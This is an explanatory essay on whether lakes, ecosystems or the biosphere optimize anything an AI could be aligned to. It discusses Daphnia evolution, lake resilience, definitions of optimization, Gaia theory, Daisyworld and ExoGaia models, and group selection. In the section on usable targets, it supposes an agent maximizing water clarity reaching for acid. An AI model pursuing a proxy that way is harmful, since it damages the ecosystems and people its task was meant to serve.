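# Do ecosystems optimize anything that an AI could usefully be aligned to?

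## What it would mean for an ecosystem to have a goal that an AI could share

Some writers on artificial intelligence propose that AI systems should take their goals from nature. Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, argued that AI should care for the well-being of the whole planetary system rather than of one species, and remarked that people often interpret the biosphere as "naturally striving for a certain equilibrium". If the biosphere does strive for something, developers could in principle build an AI that pursues the same goal. Otherwise, whoever writes the AI's goals would be choosing them rather than taking them from the biosphere.

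An alignment target is whatever an AI system's goals ought to match, such as a person's intentions, a set of values or a measured quantity. Most researchers base this target on people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Korecki quotes, would make realizing human preferences the only objective of machines. Korecki objects that humans do not all share the same values. An ecosystem is the organisms of a place together with the physical surroundings they exchange matter and energy with, so a lake ecosystem includes the water and the mud as well as the fish. The biosphere is all life on Earth together with the air, water and soil it interacts with.

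Someone can want an AI to protect an ecosystem without thinking that the ecosystem has goals. A town may want a clear lake to swim in, and an AI could work to keep it clear on the town's behalf. The stronger idea at issue here is that the lake itself tends toward something, and that an AI would do well to promote it.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is the one well-supported explanation biologists have for why living things look as if they were designed for a purpose. It requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents in those differences) and unequal reproduction (some variants leave more offspring than others in their environment). Where all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become common over generations, and this happens without any foresight.

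Lake Constance, a large lake in Central Europe, provides an unusually direct record of evolution reversing. From the 1950s to about 1980, nutrient pollution filled the lake with cyanobacteria, photosynthetic microbes that are often toxic. They are poor food for *Daphnia*, small crustaceans that graze on algae and leave dormant eggs in the mud. Isanta-Navarro, Hairston and colleagues hatched eggs from layers dating to the 1980s and the 2000s (*Reversed evolution of grazer resistance to cyanobacteria*, 2021). They raised the animals on green algae and on a mixture that was one-fifth toxic cyanobacteria. On the mixture, five of the eight genetic lines from the 1980s produced three broods of viable young, while none of the lines from the 2000s reproduced.

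Earlier experiments had shown resistance rising between the 1960s and the 1980s. So resistance spread while cyanobacteria were common, and the population lost it within decades of the clean-up. Isanta-Navarro and colleagues infer that resistance must have had some disadvantage, though they could not find it, since populations from the two periods grew at about the same rate on good food. Selection on the *Daphnia* reversed direction when conditions changed, rather than moving the population towards a fixed endpoint.

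### Outcomes that maximize or minimize a quantity

When a storm washes fertilizer into a lake, the phosphorus feeds algae, which can turn the water green and keep it green. In many lakes, though, the water clears. *Resilience and Restoration of Lakes* (Carpenter and Cottingham 1997) explains how this happens. Large predatory fish keep down the number of small fish that eat plankton, which leaves plenty of large grazing plankton to eat the algae. The phosphorus ends up in the bodies of larger animals or sinks to the bottom in droppings. Whether the lake has optimized anything depends on what "optimize" means, and the word has at least three meanings that each need different evidence.

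In the weakest sense, to say that an ecosystem has a goal is only to describe its behavior with an optimization principle. For example, a chain hanging between two hooks takes the shape with the lowest gravitational potential energy of all the shapes a chain of that length could take. More generally, if *F* is the set of states a system could be in and *Q* is a quantity with a value in each state, an optimization principle is the mathematical result that the state *x\** which actually occurs satisfies *Q*(*x\**) ≥ *Q*(*x*) for every *x* in *F*, with the sign reversed for a minimum. The principle correctly predicts how the chain will hang, even though the chain has no interest in its potential energy.

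One problem with attributing a goal to an ecosystem is that someone can claim that any outcome was the target. *Defining optimization*, by Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, states this problem in general terms. For example, if *Q*(*x*) is minus the squared distance between *x* and the actual outcome, then every system maximizes *Q*.

The water clearing after a storm is not evidence for or against the claim that the lake maximizes some quantity *Q*. To support that claim, an ecologist has to define *Q* before looking, perhaps as the total flow of energy through the food web, specify which other states the lake could have reached, and show over many lakes or many storms that the state that follows has the highest *Q* among them.

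### Return after disturbance

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. This is an example of homeostasis, in which feedback keeps a variable within a range by opposing departures from it. To show that a lake "optimizes" in this sense, someone has to disturb it and see whether the affected variable returns to its range, using other lakes for comparison.

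Michael Pace and colleagues ran an experiment on lakes in Michigan, published as *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*. They gradually added nutrients to one lake and stopped when their instrument readings crossed preset limits (Samarrai, 2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*). Algal growth soon fell, and the lake came to resemble an unenriched lake nearby. A third lake, which they kept enriching, developed a large bloom. This is decent evidence of a tendency to return to the earlier state once the nutrients stop.

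The alignment literature has a version of this sense. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Billiard balls in motion do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because although the water stays inside, a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

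For Flint, weak and strong optimization differ in degree. A robot that lifts a ball over barriers makes the system robust to more kinds of interference than gravity alone would. An optimizing system also doesn't need a separate part that does the optimizing. A tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk, yet it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree is in charge. A lake that clears after storms fits this definition. Its targets are the clear-water states, and its basin includes every state from which it still recovers. Flint even counts life on Earth as an optimizing system, and describes an existential catastrophe as life leaving its basin.

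Flint acknowledges that the definition nearly coincides with an older idea, the attractor of dynamical systems theory, which is the mathematics of systems whose present state governs how they change. That makes the definition precise but rather easy to satisfy. Dovetail's researchers accept that attractors count as optimization but call them the boring kind. They are mainly interested in agents, which they describe as "trying" to bring changes about in a way that a rolling ball is not. The Michigan experiment groups the lake with the ball and provides no reason to classify it as an agent.

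*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two self-maintaining conditions that a lake can return to. In clear lakes, underwater plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter grazers from fish. In turbid lakes, murky water keeps the plants from growing, so waves and feeding fish stir up the bare mud and keep the water murky. In the computer model of *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, both conditions are stable when the lake receives between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. Within that range, the lake's history determines which condition it is in.

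Real lakes may not have two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated data with and without two stable states. If there were two, averaging over more years should split the lakes into two clusters and should not improve the fit of a single line relating chlorophyll (a measure of algae) to phosphorus. The real lakes did not split into two clusters, and averaging improved the fit. Among the 99 lakes with five years of records, phosphorus accounted for about 70% of the variation in one year's chlorophyll and 83% of the variation in the five-year average.

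This is strong evidence against a view that many ecologists had treated as settled, at least as an account of long-term algae levels. But the dispute makes little difference to the question of goals, because a lake doesn't tend toward clear water as such in either view. In one, it can settle into a murky state as firmly as a clear one, and in the other, its nutrient supply determines where it settles.

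### Parts that are there because of what they do

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) explains the difference between these effects by ancestry. Pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is partly why hearts exist today, while the noise contributed nothing. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, while the noise is a byproduct, an effect of a system's parts that did not cause those parts to be there. Byproducts can still be very useful. Noses hold up glasses, for example, though that isn't why people have noses.

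In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright turned the idea into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reproduces: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. 1000-Word Philosophy raises a difficulty for the evolutionary reading of this formula. A heart's supposed goal is to pump its owner's blood, not the blood of ancestors, so evolutionary history seems to explain the heart by the wrong event. A defender can answer that history explains the kind of organ, and that each heart has its function as one of that kind. The dispute doesn't affect the contrast between pumping, which is the heart's function, and thumping, which is a side effect, and this contrast is what matters for lakes.

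*Daphnia* eat algae, which clears the water. Those that fed well left more young, which explains why the lake's *Daphnia* are so good at eating algae. The clear water seems to be a side effect, like the thump of a heart. To show that clearing the water is a function, a biologist would need evidence that the grazers are there because it helped earlier lake communities outlast others or give rise to new ones. The record from Lake Constance does not provide that evidence. Isanta-Navarro and colleagues measured an advantage to the *Daphnia*, not to the lake community. When the pollution fell, the population lost its resistance, even though resistant grazers would presumably have helped keep the lake clear in any later bloom.

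Philosophers also have looser accounts of function, and ecosystems meet them more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. On this account, grazers have the function of clearing the lake. But whatever contributes to disease or death also has a function, so the account does not distinguish goals from other capacities. On organizational accounts, a part has a function if it helps maintain the system that maintains it. Underwater plants seem to qualify, since they keep the water clear enough for light to reach them. The algae of a turbid lake also seem to qualify, since they shade out the plants and then feed on nutrients from mud that the plants no longer protect.

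### What a usable target has to satisfy

If an ecosystem does optimize something in one of these senses, whether an AI could usefully adopt it as a goal depends on five questions.

1. Is there such a quantity? "The health of the lake" does not name one until someone specifies what to measure and which direction counts as more.

2. Does the tendency hold outside special conditions? Water samples in *Response of Natural Cyanobacteria and Algae Assemblages to a Nutrient Pulse* absorbed added nutrients fairly well if they came from less polluted waters, and much less well if they came from polluted ones. In the small experimental ecosystems of *Aquatic ecosystem responds differently to press and pulse nutrient disturbances*, phosphorus did not fall back to its earlier level after each pulse, especially where there was already a lot of it.

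3. Can anyone measure it? Ecologists often use the speed of return as a measure of resilience. Yet Carpenter and Cottingham report that lakes with shorter food chains return faster and are worse at absorbing pulses of phosphorus. An AI that ranked lakes by speed of return would favour the ones that turn green more easily.

4. Is it worth promoting? Degraded lakes are resilient too, and Carpenter and Cottingham note that this resilience can defeat attempts to restore them. An AI whose goal was to help every ecosystem back to its previous state would sometimes be working against the people trying to clean up the water.

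5. Does it stay good when a capable agent pushes on it? A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands for what someone really wants, and the two can come apart under pressure. Clear water is a reasonable proxy for a healthy lake, until something starts maximizing it. Acid rain strips lakes of the organic compounds that stain them, so the water lets more ultraviolet light through and the organisms in it suffer for it. An agent with no other instructions than to make the water transparent might well reach for acid. Korecki shares the worry, and warns that optimizing a single objective in the biosphere can have unforeseen consequences.

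Scientists disagree about whether, and in what sense, ecosystems have goals. Defenders of the Gaia hypothesis hold that life and its surroundings regulate themselves in a way that keeps the Earth fit for life. Critics reply that natural selection cannot give an ecosystem or a planet goals, and some of Gaia's defenders answer that selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction. Other scientists look for a physical quantity, such as energy use or entropy production, that ecosystems maximize. Some writers on AI would draw a machine's goals or training from nature. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), for example, describes training language models on documented cases of how humans, the biosphere and AI depend on one another. Others would hold AI to ecological limits that people choose. *Position* (2026) calls for "planet-centered" AI and examines how such systems can support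 the long-term stability of the Earth systems that societies live within.

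## The view that life keeps the Earth habitable

The chemist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that the Earth regulates itself, in 1972 and developed it with the microbiologist Lynn Margulis. It is the best-known reason for thinking that the biosphere as a whole tends toward something.

### The air and the young Sun

The idea came out of the search for life on Mars. Lovelock reasoned that organisms on another planet would reveal their presence by filling its air with gases that react with one another. Earth's air contains two such gases, oxygen and methane. A methane molecule survives only about seven years, so microbes have to keep replacing the gas. Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, put this mixture some 30 orders of magnitude away from chemical equilibrium, the state in which the gases would have finished reacting. The air of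 Venus and Mars is close to equilibrium and consists mostly of carbon dioxide. Lovelock and Margulis argued that Earth's would be much the same without life, because sunlight and lightning would slowly combine nitrogen and oxygen into nitrates, which would dissolve in the sea and leave carbon dioxide as the main gas.

Lovelock and Margulis's other main evidence concerns the Sun, which brightens as it ages. They took the increase since life began to be at least 30%, and possibly as much as 100%. They calculated that the early Earth would have been below freezing if its atmosphere had been like today's. Yet rocks contain evidence of liquid water throughout that time, and they concluded that the oceans never froze and that the average temperature never rose above 50 °C. One proposal at the time was that microbes had warmed the young planet by releasing ammonia, a greenhouse gas. Lovelock and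 Margulis thought this could not be the whole explanation, because the planet could have cooled irreversibly if the ammonia supply had failed or a vigorous ammonia-eating microbe had evolved. They inferred that life must have had some way of sensing such dangers and counteracting them.

The chemistry is very good evidence that life makes the air what it is, but poor evidence that life regulates it. Lovelock and Margulis asked how such an unbalanced atmosphere could stay stable for so long without homeostasis. It could if organisms released a gas at a steady rate *R* and each molecule lasted *t* years on average. The amount in the air would settle at *R* × *t* and stay there, far from chemical equilibrium. If the organisms doubled their output, the amount would double too, and nothing would push it back. The temperature record is better evidence of regulation, because the Sun brightened and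 something seems to have compensated. But the record doesn't show how much of the compensation came from life and how much came from reactions between air and rock that would have happened anyway.

### Weak, middle and strong claims

People who argue about Gaia are often arguing about different claims.

- The weak claim is that organisms have a large influence on the planet's air, water and soil. It goes by the name "influential Gaia" in New World Encyclopedia's *Gaia theory*, and the oxygen in the air is enough to establish it.
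- The middle claim is that this influence tends to stabilize conditions, by opposing disturbances.
- The strong claim is that life stabilizes conditions because doing so benefits life. Regulation would then be a function and not just a useful byproduct.

In 1974 Lovelock and Margulis made the strong claim, writing of homeostasis "by and for the biosphere". They described the atmosphere as a contrivance with a set of purposes and asked what each gas was for. Making methane takes up to 5% of the energy that photosynthesis captures, and they did not believe that biology would waste so much. They suggested that methane carries hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen escapes to space, which helps maintain the oxygen level. They thought ammonia keeps rain from becoming too acidic.

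The argument from waste is weak. Microbes get energy by making methane, which explains why they make it whether or not the planet benefits.

Lovelock later retreated somewhat, and in *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia* (1989) he called the wording of the early papers "sometimes poetic" and restated the hypothesis as regulation at a state tolerable for living things. Present-day defenders also tend to word the hypothesis carefully. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) define it as the claim that planet-wide behaviours such as temperature regulation are generally beneficial for life. This is stronger than the middle claim, since stable conditions could in principle be bad for life, but weaker than the strong claim, because regulation can benefit life without existing for that reason.

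### Daisyworld

Early critics, including the biologists Richard Dawkins and W. Ford Doolittle, objected that organisms cannot plan for the good of a planet. Lovelock invented an imaginary planet to show that regulation needs no planning, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) recount in *Daisyworld*. Watson and Lovelock (1983) analysed the imaginary planet in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, calling it a parable and warning that they were not trying to model the Earth.

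Daisyworld has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and its star slowly brightens. Its only living things are black daisies and white daisies. Albedo, the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects, is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies.

How fast a daisy grows depends only on the temperature *T* where it stands, in degrees Celsius:

*β* = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − *T*)²

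The growth rate *β* peaks at 1 when the temperature is 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Both colours have the same curve. The area *c* that one colour covers then changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = *c* (*xβ* − *γ*)

where *x* is the share of the planet that is still bare and *γ* is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. Each colour spreads as long as its growth, scaled down by the shortage of space, exceeds its death rate.

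The planet's average temperature *P* depends on the balance between the heat it gives off and the sunlight it absorbs:

*σ* (*P* + 273)⁴ = *SL* (1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the planet's albedo, averaged over black, white and bare areas, *L* is the brightness of the star, and *S* and *σ* are constants. The last equation makes dark places warmer than pale ones. Daisies with albedo *a* live at a temperature of roughly

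*T* = *P* + 20 (*A* − *a*)

so black daisies are always 10 °C warmer than white ones.

Regulation follows from these equations. When both colours hold steady areas, growth balances death for each of them, so *xβ* = *γ*. They share the same bare ground and death rate, so they must also have the same growth rate. Since the growth curve is symmetrical and their temperatures differ by 10 °C, they must be 5 °C on either side of its peak, with the black daisies at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. These temperatures don't depend on the star's brightness, so as long as both colours survive, a change in sunlight alters the areas they cover but not their temperatures.

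The planet as a whole actually cools as the star brightens, from about 26 °C, when almost all the daisies are black, to about 19 °C, when almost all are white. Putting the black daisies' temperature and albedo into the last equation gives *P* = 32.5 − 20*A*. As the star brightens, white daisies take over ground from black ones, which raises *A* and so lowers *P*.

In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) measured how far this regulation extends. They gradually raised the star's brightness from 0.5 to 1.7, in the model's units. Black daisies took hold at 0.68 and warmed the planet quickly. White daisies then appeared and gradually replaced them, but at 1.5 they overheated and everything died. While daisies were alive, the extra sunlight would have warmed a lifeless planet by 60 °C, but the temperature stayed within an 11 °C range. Grey daisies, which have the same albedo as the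 ground and so cannot affect the temperature, survived only from 0.74 to 1.11.

The collapse is hard to reverse. When Lenton and Lovelock dimmed the star again, white daisies could not return until its brightness had fallen to 1.16. At a brightness between 1.16 and 1.5, Daisyworld can therefore be alive or dead, depending on its history, much as some ecologists think a shallow lake can be clear or murky.

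Daisyworld optimizes in the sense that its temperature recovers after a disturbance. Lenton and Lovelock killed half the daisies at each level of solar brightness, and over most of the range the temperature recovered within a few cycles of growth and death. At a brightness of about 1.35, the same cull ended all life. Unlike a household thermostat, Daisyworld has no stored target temperature. The temperature it returns to comes from the shape of the growth curve and the competition for space.

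The model makes the middle claim credible but does not support the strong one. White daisies spread in the heat because being white keeps them cool. They also cool the planet as a byproduct, and in this model the local and global effects happen to work in the same direction. Lenton and Lovelock acknowledge that this makes Daisyworld a special case.

Watson and Lovelock tried to make this temperature regulation fail. In one version of the model, white clouds with an albedo of 0.8 form over the black daisies, so black daisies cool the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies die out, since both colours now cool the planet and the black ones live better in the cold. The temperature still stays fairly steady. Daisies grow best at one temperature and more slowly above or below it, so whichever way they push the temperature, they eventually reach conditions where more daisies means slower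 growth.

Cheating does not destroy the regulation either. Lenton and Lovelock added grey daisies that make no pigment and therefore grow 5% faster. These dominated while the planet was comfortable, but once the heat became severe, the benefit of being white outweighed the slower growth.

### Whether the regulation is built in

Doolittle is still unconvinced. Arthur and Wilkinson report his charge that Daisyworld's regulation is "baked in". The model's growth curve offers one way to make the charge precise. Every daisy grows best at 22.5 °C, and its descendants cannot evolve a different optimum. If the planet settles near 22.5 °C, that may be because the modellers fixed this optimum in advance.

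In *Darwinian Daisyworld*, Robertson and Robinson (1998) allowed the daisies' best growing temperature to shift toward the prevailing temperature, and Daisyworld lost its ability to regulate temperature. In the original model, warming harms some daisies and helps others, and the resulting change in the planet's colour opposes the warming. If the daisies adapt to the heat instead, warming no longer changes which of them grow best, so nothing opposes it.

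Lenton and Lovelock reply that Robertson and Robinson let the daisies adapt to any temperature without growing more slowly. Real organisms cannot do this, because heat and cold eventually damage their structures. When Lenton and Lovelock limited how far the daisies could adapt, and slowed their growth near the limits, the daisies regulated the temperature again. Life then lasted from a brightness of 0.51 to 2.32, a much wider range than in the original model.

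The reply is a good one, but its own figures show that regulation was much weaker when the daisies could adapt. In the original Daisyworld, a small change in sunlight changed the temperature of a lifeless planet about five times as much, on average, as that of the living one. With daisies that could adapt within limits, the ratio was only about 1.4. Life lasted longer mainly because the daisies could tolerate a wider range of temperatures, and the planet's temperature was much less steady. So the long survival of life on a planet is not by itself evidence that life has been regulating anything.

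Adaptation also complicates the idea that conditions are "optimal for life". In *Darwinian Selection Leads to Gaia*, Staley (2002) describes the strongest form of the Gaia hypothesis as the claim that life and its surroundings keep conditions close to that optimum. He notes that Gaia theory treats the optimum as a fixed property of organisms. In his model, organisms inherit their optimum and natural selection can change it, so the optimum and the actual conditions move toward each other until they match. The resulting conditions are optimal for the organisms present, but organisms that had adapted to a hotter or colder planet could have found that planet optimal too.

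### Models with evolving microbes

Daisyworld assumes that a trait which stabilizes the environment also benefits the organism that has it. Later modellers dropped this assumption, and McDonald-Gibson, Dyke and colleagues (2008) obtained regulation without it in *Environmental regulation can arise under minimal assumptions*.

Williams and Lenton (2007) went further in *The Flask model*, which simulates microbes in a flask of liquid supplied with nutrients. They started each flask with identical microbes and let mutations change which nutrients the microbes took up, which they released, and how they affected and responded to other conditions in the flask. The microbes' effects on those conditions were a byproduct of growth and used no extra resources. Although the model's rules didn't include recycling, it emerged reliably as some microbes evolved to live on what others released, and the total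 population grew as a result.

In some flasks, a "rebel" microbe evolved that grew fast on a neglected nutrient and pushed conditions away from those that suited the other microbes. The population then crashed and recycling stopped. They often recovered later, but in extreme cases everything in the flask died. This happened even though Williams and Lenton put no limit on the conditions to which the microbes could in theory adapt. Nutrient recycling therefore does not depend on a fixed preference, but it does not prevent one microbe from making conditions unsuitable for the others.

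Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to whole planets in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*. Their model, ExoGaia, has eight gases, each of which either traps heat or reflects sunlight. Geological reactions turn some gases into others, through a network randomly generated for each planet. Each microbe species eats one gas and releases another, and mutation produces new species with new diets. All species grow best at 1,000 units of temperature. The star alone would warm a planet to only 500, so life needs an atmosphere that traps heat.

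On most of these planets, however, the atmosphere keeps thickening until the planet is far too hot. Nicholson and colleagues introduced a single species as the temperature passed through 1,000 and followed it for half a million time steps. Life could survive by eating the heat-trapping gases. When the planet was slightly cooler than the microbes' best temperature, warming made them multiply, so they ate more of the gases and the planet cooled again. Above that temperature, warming killed microbes, so the gases built up and the planet overheated.

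They simulated 100 planets at each of nine levels of connectivity, the chance that a geological reaction links any two gases, and introduced life to each planet 100 separate times. The table gives the number of planets with each outcome at five of the nine levels.

| Connectivity | Life always lasted to the end | Life never took hold | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 18 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 38 | 55 |
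| 0.5 | 31 | 39 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 64 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 12 | 11 |

Over all nine levels, life lasted every time on 305 of the 900 planets and failed to take hold every time on 237. Nicholson and colleagues caution that these proportions depend on the set of gases they chose and cannot be applied to real planets. The more informative result is that life did best where geology already turned waste gases back into food, so the microbes had less recycling to do themselves and shared the regulation with geology.

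Life did not keep every planet habitable. Some planets had little heat-trapping gas, and the microbes ate it, froze the planet and died out. On others, life took hold but died out at unpredictable times. On one of these, the temperature stayed in check for about 55,000 steps, with occasional population explosions. The first explosion came when a new species began to eat a cooling gas that had built up, and the last ended in extinction. On another planet, survival depended on whether microbes evolved in time to eat one strongly warming gas. They did in one run, and life survived to the end, but in another they did not and the planet overheated.

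A habitable temperature could even be a bad sign for life's survival. Forty-four planets would have had a habitable temperature without life, but life survived in every run on only one of them. On most of the others, the microbes used up the gases that had kept the planet warm.

ExoGaia's planets orbited a star of constant brightness. Alcabes, Olson and Abbot (2020) added shocks in *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations*, using 100 planets at a connectivity of 0.4. Life usually survived a sudden change of about 15% in incoming energy, up or down, but it survived on none of the planets after a change of about 30%. Life withstood slow warming much better, and died out on every planet only when incoming energy had increased by 140%. On one planet that Alcabes and colleagues examined closely, life ended when the microbes had removed all the heat-trapping gas and could no longer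 cool the planet. These experiments are a proper test of homeostasis, and they confirm that regulation is not inevitable, since it arose on only some of the planets even without a shock.

None of this fully answers Robertson and Robinson, because every microbe in ExoGaia still has the same fixed best temperature. Arthur and Nicholson (2023) defend this assumption in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, a study of a related model that also lets species help and harm one another directly. They argue that if organisms cannot adapt, any improvement in survival must come from life improving its surroundings, which is the part of Gaia theory that more people doubt. This is a sensible way to isolate one effect, but it cannot show how strong that effect would be if organisms were also adapting, as they do on Earth. The best available estimate of that is still the weak regulation that Lenton and Lovelock found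 in their adapting daisies.

### What the feedback holds steady

Lovelock and Margulis began their 1974 paper by asserting that conditions over most of the Earth's surface had never varied from those most favourable for life. The models support a more modest claim. In Daisyworld, neither black nor white daisies live at their best temperature while both are present, and the black daisies die out well before regulation fails. On ExoGaia's stable planets, the temperature settles below the microbes' best, where they reproduce just fast enough to replace those that die. Nicholson and colleagues counted a run as a success if any microbes were alive at the end.

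Lovelock's later word, "tolerable", is therefore more accurate, and it applies to life in general rather than to any particular kind. Lovelock and Margulis gave the example of free oxygen, which was a catastrophic pollutant when it first built up in the air, between one and two billion years ago by their reckoning. They supposed that it destroyed a vast range of species and drove others into airless mud, where their descendants still live. Because life as a whole continued, they counted the episode as a crisis that regulation had survived.

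## The view that natural selection cannot give an ecosystem or a planet goals

Lovelock and Margulis held that life regulates the air for its own benefit. Many evolutionary biologists objected that natural selection could not have produced such regulation. Their argument also applies to single ecosystems.

1. If nobody designed a complex arrangement that serves some end, it came from natural selection among things that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences.
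2. There is only one biosphere, and it has no offspring.
3. There are many ecosystems, but they have blurred edges and no clear parents, so they don't pass on their differences as organisms do.
4. Neither the biosphere nor an ecosystem therefore has arrangements that serve ends of its own. Where life stabilizes its surroundings, this is a byproduct of selection on genes and organisms.
5. Selection on genes and organisms doesn't favour traits for stabilizing the whole, so nothing keeps these byproducts stabilizing.

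### Williams, Doolittle and Dawkins

The first premise owes most to the biologist George Williams, whose book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) attacked explaining traits by their benefit to groups. *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (Sober and Wilson, 2011) retells his example of the earthworm. Worms improve the soil, but their guts evolved because they helped individual worms feed, so the better soil is a lucky side effect. Sober and Wilson call the rule Williams' Principle: adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. They disagree with Williams about group selection (natural selection among groups), but they think both sides should accept the principle.

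Doolittle applied similar reasoning to Gaia in "Is Nature Really Motherly?" (1981). In *1981* (2022), Clarke and Dutreuil describe the essay as one of the first published attacks on the hypothesis. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2022), Doolittle recalls that he found Lovelock's first book charming but thought it was badly wrong about evolution. His close friend Margulis helped him publish the essay, and she and Lovelock replied to it in the same magazine.

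The essay's main point was about timing, as the passage quoted in Meynell and Lopez's *Gaia* (2025) shows. Suppose some microbe helps keep the climate stable by holding back in some way. If it stopped, the climate might take thousands or millions of years to deteriorate. Long before then, mutants that did not hold back could have replaced all the microbes that did.

Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that for planets to evolve regulation the way animals did, there would have to be many rival biospheres, most of which had failed, so that the universe was "full of dead planets" with a few well-regulated ones among them. The successful planets would also have to send copies of their life to new planets. Dawkins considered the reply that ordinary selection within one planet could produce global adaptations, but he doubted that anyone could build a working model of this.

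Watson and Lovelock published Daisyworld the next year. In this model, ordinary selection within one planet regulates the temperature, but only as a byproduct. Dawkins had objected to global *adaptations*, so his objection counts against the strong Gaia claim, that regulation exists for life's benefit, but not against the middle claim.

Daisyworld also shows that the last step of the argument goes too far, because a byproduct can be dependable. The planet's temperature recovers after a cull of the daisies without any selection among planets. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that selection does not tend to restore regulation if the organisms change in a way that ends it, as Robertson and Robinson's daisies did. Williams similarly argued that the side effects of what individuals do can build up to harm a group, just as they can to benefit it.

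### Why a costly trait disappears

White daisies benefit from their own whiteness, but Dawkins was more concerned with traits that help the whole and harm the organism that has them. He complained that nature programmes presented dung beetles and other scavengers as selfless sanitary workers, even though organisms that help their ecosystem to their own detriment tend to reproduce less than rivals that exploit them.

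An invented example shows how this works. A pond contains two types of microbe. Cleaners make an enzyme that breaks down a poison in the water, and freeloaders do not. The cleaner water benefits everyone equally, but only the cleaners pay for the enzyme. Let *p* be the share of cleaners, and suppose that the average number of descendants each microbe leaves in the next generation is

- 2 + 2*p* for a freeloader
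- 2 + 2*p* − 1 for a cleaner.

A pond with only cleaners does better than one with only freeloaders, since its members leave 3 descendants each instead of 2. In any mixed pond, however, a cleaner leaves one fewer than a freeloader. The share of cleaners in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p* (1 + 2*p*) / (2 + *p*)

which is smaller than *p* whenever both types are present. The table starts with 90% cleaners.

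| Generation | Share of cleaners | Average descendants per microbe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.90 |
| 5 | 64% | 2.64 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.18 |
| 15 | 1% | 2.01 |

Even the freeloaders leave fewer descendants over time, falling from 3.8 each at the start to about 2 by the fifteenth generation, because they have displaced the microbes that kept the water clean. If the microbes could not live without the enzyme, natural selection could drive them all extinct.

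### When group selection works

Cleaners can still increase as a share of all microbes if they are concentrated in some ponds more than others. Suppose two ponds each hold 100 microbes, with 90% cleaners in the first and 10% in the second. After a generation, the first pond has 252 cleaners and 38 freeloaders, and the second has 12 cleaners and 198 freeloaders. The cleaners' share has fallen in both ponds, from 90% to 87% and from 10% to 6%. But their share of all the microbes has risen from 50% to 52.8%, because the population grew faster in the pond with more cleaners.

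The ponds have to differ a lot for this to happen. If they start with 80% and 20% cleaners instead, the overall share falls to 47.2%. In general, let *b* be the benefit of living in a pond with only cleaners, *c* the cost of being one, and *r* the fraction of the variation in type that lies between ponds rather than within them. With ponds of equal size, cleaners gain overall when

*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so *r* has to exceed 0.5. *r* is 0.64 for the first pair of ponds and 0.36 for the second. The rule has the same form as the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for when animals should help their relatives. Sober and Wilson point out that *r* can come from any correlation between the types that interact, not only from kinship.

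The gain is only temporary if the ponds stay separate, because freeloaders eventually take over each one. For it to last, cleaners have to found new ponds together before that happens. Group selection is therefore strongest when groups exchange few migrants and their members pass through few generations for each generation of groups.

Selection on partnerships has produced some very successful organisms. Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski (2022), in *Community-level evolutionary processes*, give lichens and the complex cells of plants and animals as examples. Both began as partnerships between separate lineages, and became units that could evolve by natural selection once the partners passed to the next generation together. These partnerships involve only a few species, whereas a lake may contain thousands.

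A single biosphere has no other biosphere to differ from, so *r* is zero at that level. A benefit to the whole, however large, therefore cannot make selection favour a trait that reduces the survival or reproduction of the organisms that carry it. Such a trait would need some other explanation, such as an advantage to relatives or neighbours.

### Whether ecosystems have parents

Because there are many ecosystems, the argument that natural selection cannot give them goals rests mainly on inheritance. Organisms pass traits from parent to offspring through DNA and germ cells, and Lean and colleagues ask what the comparable structures are for a community, meaning all the species that live together in a place. A pond that dries out and refills may get its new inhabitants from many other ponds, in which case none of those ponds is its parent.

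Some ecologists have looked for inheritance in foundation species, such as the cottonwood tree, which shape the conditions that other species live in. They grow genetically different plants in the same conditions, record which other species each one attracts, and calculate the heritability of the resulting community:

*H*² = *V*<sub>G</sub> / *V*<sub>P</sub>

*V*<sub>P</sub> is the total variation among the communities in some trait, such as the mix of insects, and *V*<sub>G</sub> is the part associated with the plants' genes. If *H*² is well above zero, communities can appear to inherit their traits.

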